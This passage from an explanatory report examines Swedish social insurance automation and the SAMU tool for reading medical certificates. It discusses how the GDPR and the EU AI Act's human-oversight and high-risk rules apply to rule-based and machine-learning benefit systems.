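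The Omnibus also requires the Commission's guidelines on the high-risk rules to cover Article 26, with particular attention to the needs of local public authorities. The guidelines could clarify what "necessary support" means for someone such as a caseworker with six minutes per claim. The Omnibus sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on AI in regulated products, but none for the guidelines on Article 26.

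## What Enqvist found in Swedish social insurance

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, decides on most of the country's social security benefits, and software makes nearly all the decisions for some of them. Enqvist has studied this automation and SAMU, an AI tool that helps caseworkers read medical certificates in cases too complicated to automate.

### Decisions without a caseworker

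Sweden's general child allowance has been fully automated since 1979, according to Enqvist's *Striking the Balance* (2023). The allowance suits automation because it is a fixed amount for every child under 16 and the conditions are easy to verify. For the dental care subsidy, the agency reported in 2023 that software handled and decided about 99% of cases. For parental benefit, *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation* gives a figure of 65–71%, taken from the agency's annual report for 2022.

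Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026) describes how such a decision is made. An application opens a case, and the software checks the available information against the conditions for the benefit. If the claim meets them all, the software approves it and pays the benefit. If the claim fails a condition or lacks information, the case goes to a caseworker, who sees why it stopped. The caseworker can add what is missing or decide the case manually, and the automated process then continues.

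On this description, the software grants claims and leaves possible refusals to people, which makes the 99% figure less alarming than it looks. But if the software wrongly approves a claim, no caseworker sees it, and the claimant may later have to repay the money.

Enqvist explains that Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act generally permits authorities to automate decisions but leaves the limits to other rules. An authority must ask, for example, whether its software can reliably apply a vague condition and whether it can give reasons for a decision. The Social Insurance Agency has only partly automated decisions on sickness benefit, because it considered that a claimant's capacity for work needs individual assessment.

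### What the AI Act may leave out

In the 2024 comparison, Enqvist examines how the GDPR and the AI Act apply to two common types of system: rule-based systems that decide claims by themselves, as in parental benefit, and machine-learning systems, such as SAMU, that support caseworkers.

| | Rule-based system that decides alone | Machine-learning decision support |
|---|---|---|
| General rules of the GDPR | Apply | Apply |
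| Article 22 of the GDPR | Applies | Probably does not apply |
| AI Act | Probably does not apply | Applies |
| Human oversight under the AI Act | Probably no duty | A duty if the system is high-risk |

The difference comes from the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which EU legislators designed to exclude simpler software that authorities had used for years. Enqvist thinks most rule-based benefit systems will fall outside the definition, although each one needs a detailed technical assessment.

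The Act's oversight duty may therefore leave out most fully automated decisions. In 2023 Enqvist knew of no Swedish public agency that used machine learning to make formal, fully automated decisions against citizens or businesses. The Act would not require human oversight of software that decides a claim by fixed rules without a caseworker, though it could require oversight of a tool that highlights a sentence for a caseworker. The Australian Robodebt scheme might also have fallen outside the duty, since averaging a person's income is a fixed calculation.

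There is a case for treating rule-based systems differently from machine-learning systems. People write the rules and can read them, so errors are easier to trace. Enqvist accepts that rule-based systems generally carry less risk, but warns that they can apply the law too rigidly where a case calls for judgment. The GDPR still applies to them, and Enqvist expects it to remain a core source of protection. An agency will usually have to assess the risks to people's data before introducing such a system, but this does not ensure that anyone monitors the system's decisions.

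The boundary may also become harder to draw. The Swedish agency now uses AI to read scanned documents, and the extracted text can feed into automated processes. If the AI misreads a date, a rule-based system could apply its rules correctly but to the wrong date. It is unclear whether the AI Act would then cover the whole process or only the AI that reads the documents.

### Forms built for machines

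Automated decisions need data in a form that software can process. Enqvist calls this quality "structural accuracy" and distinguishes it from factual accuracy, which is whether the data are true. A rule-based system needs a circumstance recorded in a set format, such as a ticked box, while a caseworker can recognise it in many different wordings.

The agency therefore prefers online forms with tick boxes and drop-down menus that match the conditions for a benefit. It also has good reason to guide claimants, because mistakes in the information it receives are expensive. In 2019, a government-appointed delegation estimated that incorrect or outdated information accounted for about three quarters of the money wrongly paid out in Swedish welfare.

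Such forms can limit how claimants present their case. In 2019 the agency's internal reviewers found that the online form for temporary parental benefit had no free-text field. Parents whose employment situation was more complicated than the form allowed for could not explain it, even though it might affect the payment. Anyone who reviewed the case later could have seen a file that looked complete and consistent but lacked the decisive fact.

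By the time of Enqvist's 2023 article, the agency included free-text options in all its forms. One of its legal experts told Enqvist that, without a rule prescribing a form, the agency would have to accept an application on "a piece of blotting paper". But the same expert said claimants usually have to make a choice before a free-text field opens. The agency does not want them to think they must write something, and free text often leads to manual handling.

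Free text also helps only if somebody considers it. When the agency reviewed partly automated sickness benefit cases in 2019, it found that caseworkers or systems had missed information from free-text fields or attachments in 9% of them. Some of this information contradicted the medical certificate. The missed information would not always have changed the outcome, so 9% is not the rate of wrong decisions. Without a comparison with fully manual cases, it is also unclear whether automation was to blame.

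Enqvist makes a legal argument and does not claim to have measured how much the forms restrict claimants. Principles of good administration, such as the right to be heard, require an authority to let people put forward what matters in their case and to take it into account. Enqvist sees little risk in tick boxes where the conditions are clear, but suggests that it may be better not to automate a process if doing so depends heavily on highly structured data from claimants.

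### How SAMU reads a medical certificate

SAMU, whose Swedish name means "structured analysis of medical records", supports decisions on two benefits for people with long-term illness. Sickness compensation is for people whose ability to work is permanently reduced. Activity compensation is for people under 30 whose ability to work will probably be reduced for at least a year. Both require that the ability to work be reduced by at least a quarter.

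In *Svarta lådor och blinda fläckar?* ("Black boxes and blind spots?"), Enqvist (2024) compares the law on these benefits with how SAMU works. The legal part draws on legislation, preparatory works, court rulings and scholarship. The account of the tool draws mainly on agency reports and interviews with staff who helped develop and introduce it.

A diagnosis alone rarely settles a claim, because the same illness can affect people very differently. Caseworkers therefore look at whether the diagnosis causes an impairment, and whether that impairment limits what the person can do. For example, depression might impair someone's concentration so much that they can't follow written instructions for more than a few minutes.

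The chain helps caseworkers organise the evidence, but it has limited support in the law. Enqvist cites a 2022 ruling by Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court and concludes that a claimant can be entitled to compensation without a complete and logical chain. The caseworker must assess the person's situation as a whole.

The agency designed SAMU for cases with at least one psychiatric diagnosis. In 2022, such cases made up 90% of new grants of activity compensation and about half of new grants of sickness compensation. They are difficult to assess. Doctors often have to rely on what patients tell them because there are fewer objective findings than in physical illness, and many doctors find it hard to describe impairments in the way the agency wants. Most caseworkers have no medical training and may read the same certificate differently. The agency hoped that SAMU would make their analysis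 more consistent.

SAMU consists of several machine-learning models, each for one category in the World Health Organization's classification of functioning and disability. Specialists labelled passages from medical certificates so that the models could learn which wordings indicate which impairment or limitation. The training material contained about 9,200 expressions related to emotional functions alone.

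The caseworker can read the full certificate in one view and SAMU's analysis in another. The analysis lists the diagnoses, with links to medical guidance where it exists. SAMU also marks each sentence in the certificate that probably describes an impairment or activity limitation it can detect. It does not combine these findings into an overall assessment or recommend a decision.

### How the tool could steer an assessment

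One of the three connected risks Enqvist identifies is that SAMU reinforces the chain, leading caseworkers to give the chain more weight than the law does. This matters particularly in psychiatric cases, where Sweden's National Audit Office and the official who represents the public interest in social insurance cases have questioned how well it works.

Another risk is that SAMU's coverage is incomplete. When Enqvist wrote, it had 7 models for impairments and 14 for activity limitations, while the classification contains about 20 mental impairments and 80 activity limitations by the agency's count. SAMU also does not relate the certificate to jobs on the labour market, although the law requires caseworkers to assess capacity for work in relation to those jobs.

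SAMU works with probabilities, so it can miss relevant passages even within its categories. It may, for example, mark fewer passages for a patient whose doctor writes in an unusual way. If the developers make it more sensitive, it misses less but also marks more irrelevant passages.

Finally, SAMU may draw attention away from the whole person towards the parts that fit its categories. Enqvist points out that an analysis of one person's certificate is not necessarily an individual assessment. SAMU produces a separate result for each claimant, but it groups differently worded descriptions under the same category. The caseworker still has to work out what those descriptions mean for the particular claimant.

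Suppose a claimant has depression and severe back pain, and the certificate mentions that the pain makes it impossible to sit for long. SAMU marks the sentences about concentration but not the one about sitting, because it has no model for that limitation. A caseworker would find that sentence by reading the whole certificate, but one who is short of time may go straight to the marked passages and conclude that the claimant could manage a quiet desk job.

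The AI Act's idea of oversight is awkward to apply to this kind of error. The power to override an output works well when the tool gives a wrong score or wrongly marks a sentence, but when it fails to mark a sentence, the caseworker has nothing to override. To notice the omission, the caseworker has to read the certificate independently, which takes up the time the tool might have saved.

Enqvist's main worry is that caseworkers under time pressure will read mostly, or only, what SAMU has selected. Enqvist does not conclude that SAMU makes decisions unlawful. Caseworkers are free to disregard its analysis, and the agency tells them that it does not cover every category and is never completely certain. Enqvist also cautions against exaggerating the difference the tool makes, because the agency was already standardising its work through the chain and detailed internal guidance.

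Enqvist calls these problems risks rather than established effects, and does not measure how many relevant passages SAMU misses or how many decisions it changes. A legal case study can show where the tool's design departs from the law, and therefore what caseworkers need to watch for. Caseworkers also miss things in long certificates, and SAMU may catch some of them. To find out whether SAMU makes decisions better or worse, researchers would have to compare similar cases decided with and without it.

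Försäkringskassan (2025) reports that it has had difficulty estimating the effects of its AI tools, partly because introducing a tool often changes how people work.

Umeå University lists two later articles by Enqvist in the same journal, *Nordisk socialrättslig tidskrift*. The 2025 article is about assessing work capacity in people with mental health problems, the task the agency built SAMU for. The 2026 article is about the law on occupational health services.

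### Who would have to oversee SAMU

The agency is probably both provider and deployer of SAMU under the AI Act, because it develops its own AI tools and its staff took an active part in building SAMU. Enqvist's study does not assign these roles.

This changes Enqvist's warning about trusting providers. The people who set SAMU's sensitivity work for the same organisation as the caseworkers and can watch them use the tool, which an outside firm often cannot. But the agency would also assess its own design, and no independent customer would ask whether the tool misses too much.

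The caseworkers who use SAMU would be poorly placed to oversee the tool as a whole, even though they are the most obvious overseers because they decide what to make of its markings. A caseworker who notices one missed sentence cannot tell whether SAMU regularly misses sentences of that kind. To find out, someone would need to compare its markings with many full certificates. The agency could assign that task to medical advisers like those who helped train the models.

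All of this depends on whether SAMU is high-risk. *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation* finds this uncertain, because it is unclear how close a tool must come to assessing eligibility to fall under the Act's entry on public benefits. SAMU does not decide or recommend anything, but it helps caseworkers interpret the medical certificate, which is often the only evidence of reduced capacity for work. Enqvist contrasts it with Insight, an American tool that flags possible quality problems in draft benefit decisions and may be too far removed from the assessment to count as high-risk.

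Even if SAMU is on the list, Article 6(3) might exempt it as a preparatory tool that does not materially influence the outcome. The agency could argue that SAMU only helps people navigate a document. That argument is much weaker if caseworkers rely on the marked passages instead of reading the certificate.

SAMU would also lose the exemption if it profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as health or performance at work. SAMU sorts statements about a named person's health into categories of impairment, which arguably fits that definition. The agency could reply that the tool only classifies text and leaves the evaluation to the caseworker.

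Enqvist does not discuss the exemption in the comparison, but the reasoning there suggests that SAMU should be treated as high-risk. Enqvist argues that decision support can strongly influence outcomes even when an official formally decides, and that a narrow reading of the list would weaken the Act's protection. Exempting SAMU because caseworkers read the certificates themselves would also remove the Act's duty to make sure they can read them effectively. Article 6(5) requires the Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. An example involving a tool that highlights evidence would be particularly useful here.

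The agency listed SAMU as in production in May 2025. Its March 2026 report does not mention SAMU, but it describes only a small selection of AI tools and refers readers to the 2025 list for others, so it is uncertain whether caseworkers still use SAMU. If they do and it is high-risk, the agency may have until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes SAMU's design before then. The agency told Enqvist that it was considering adding physical impairments, which might count as such a change and would also correct one of SAMU's largest omissions.
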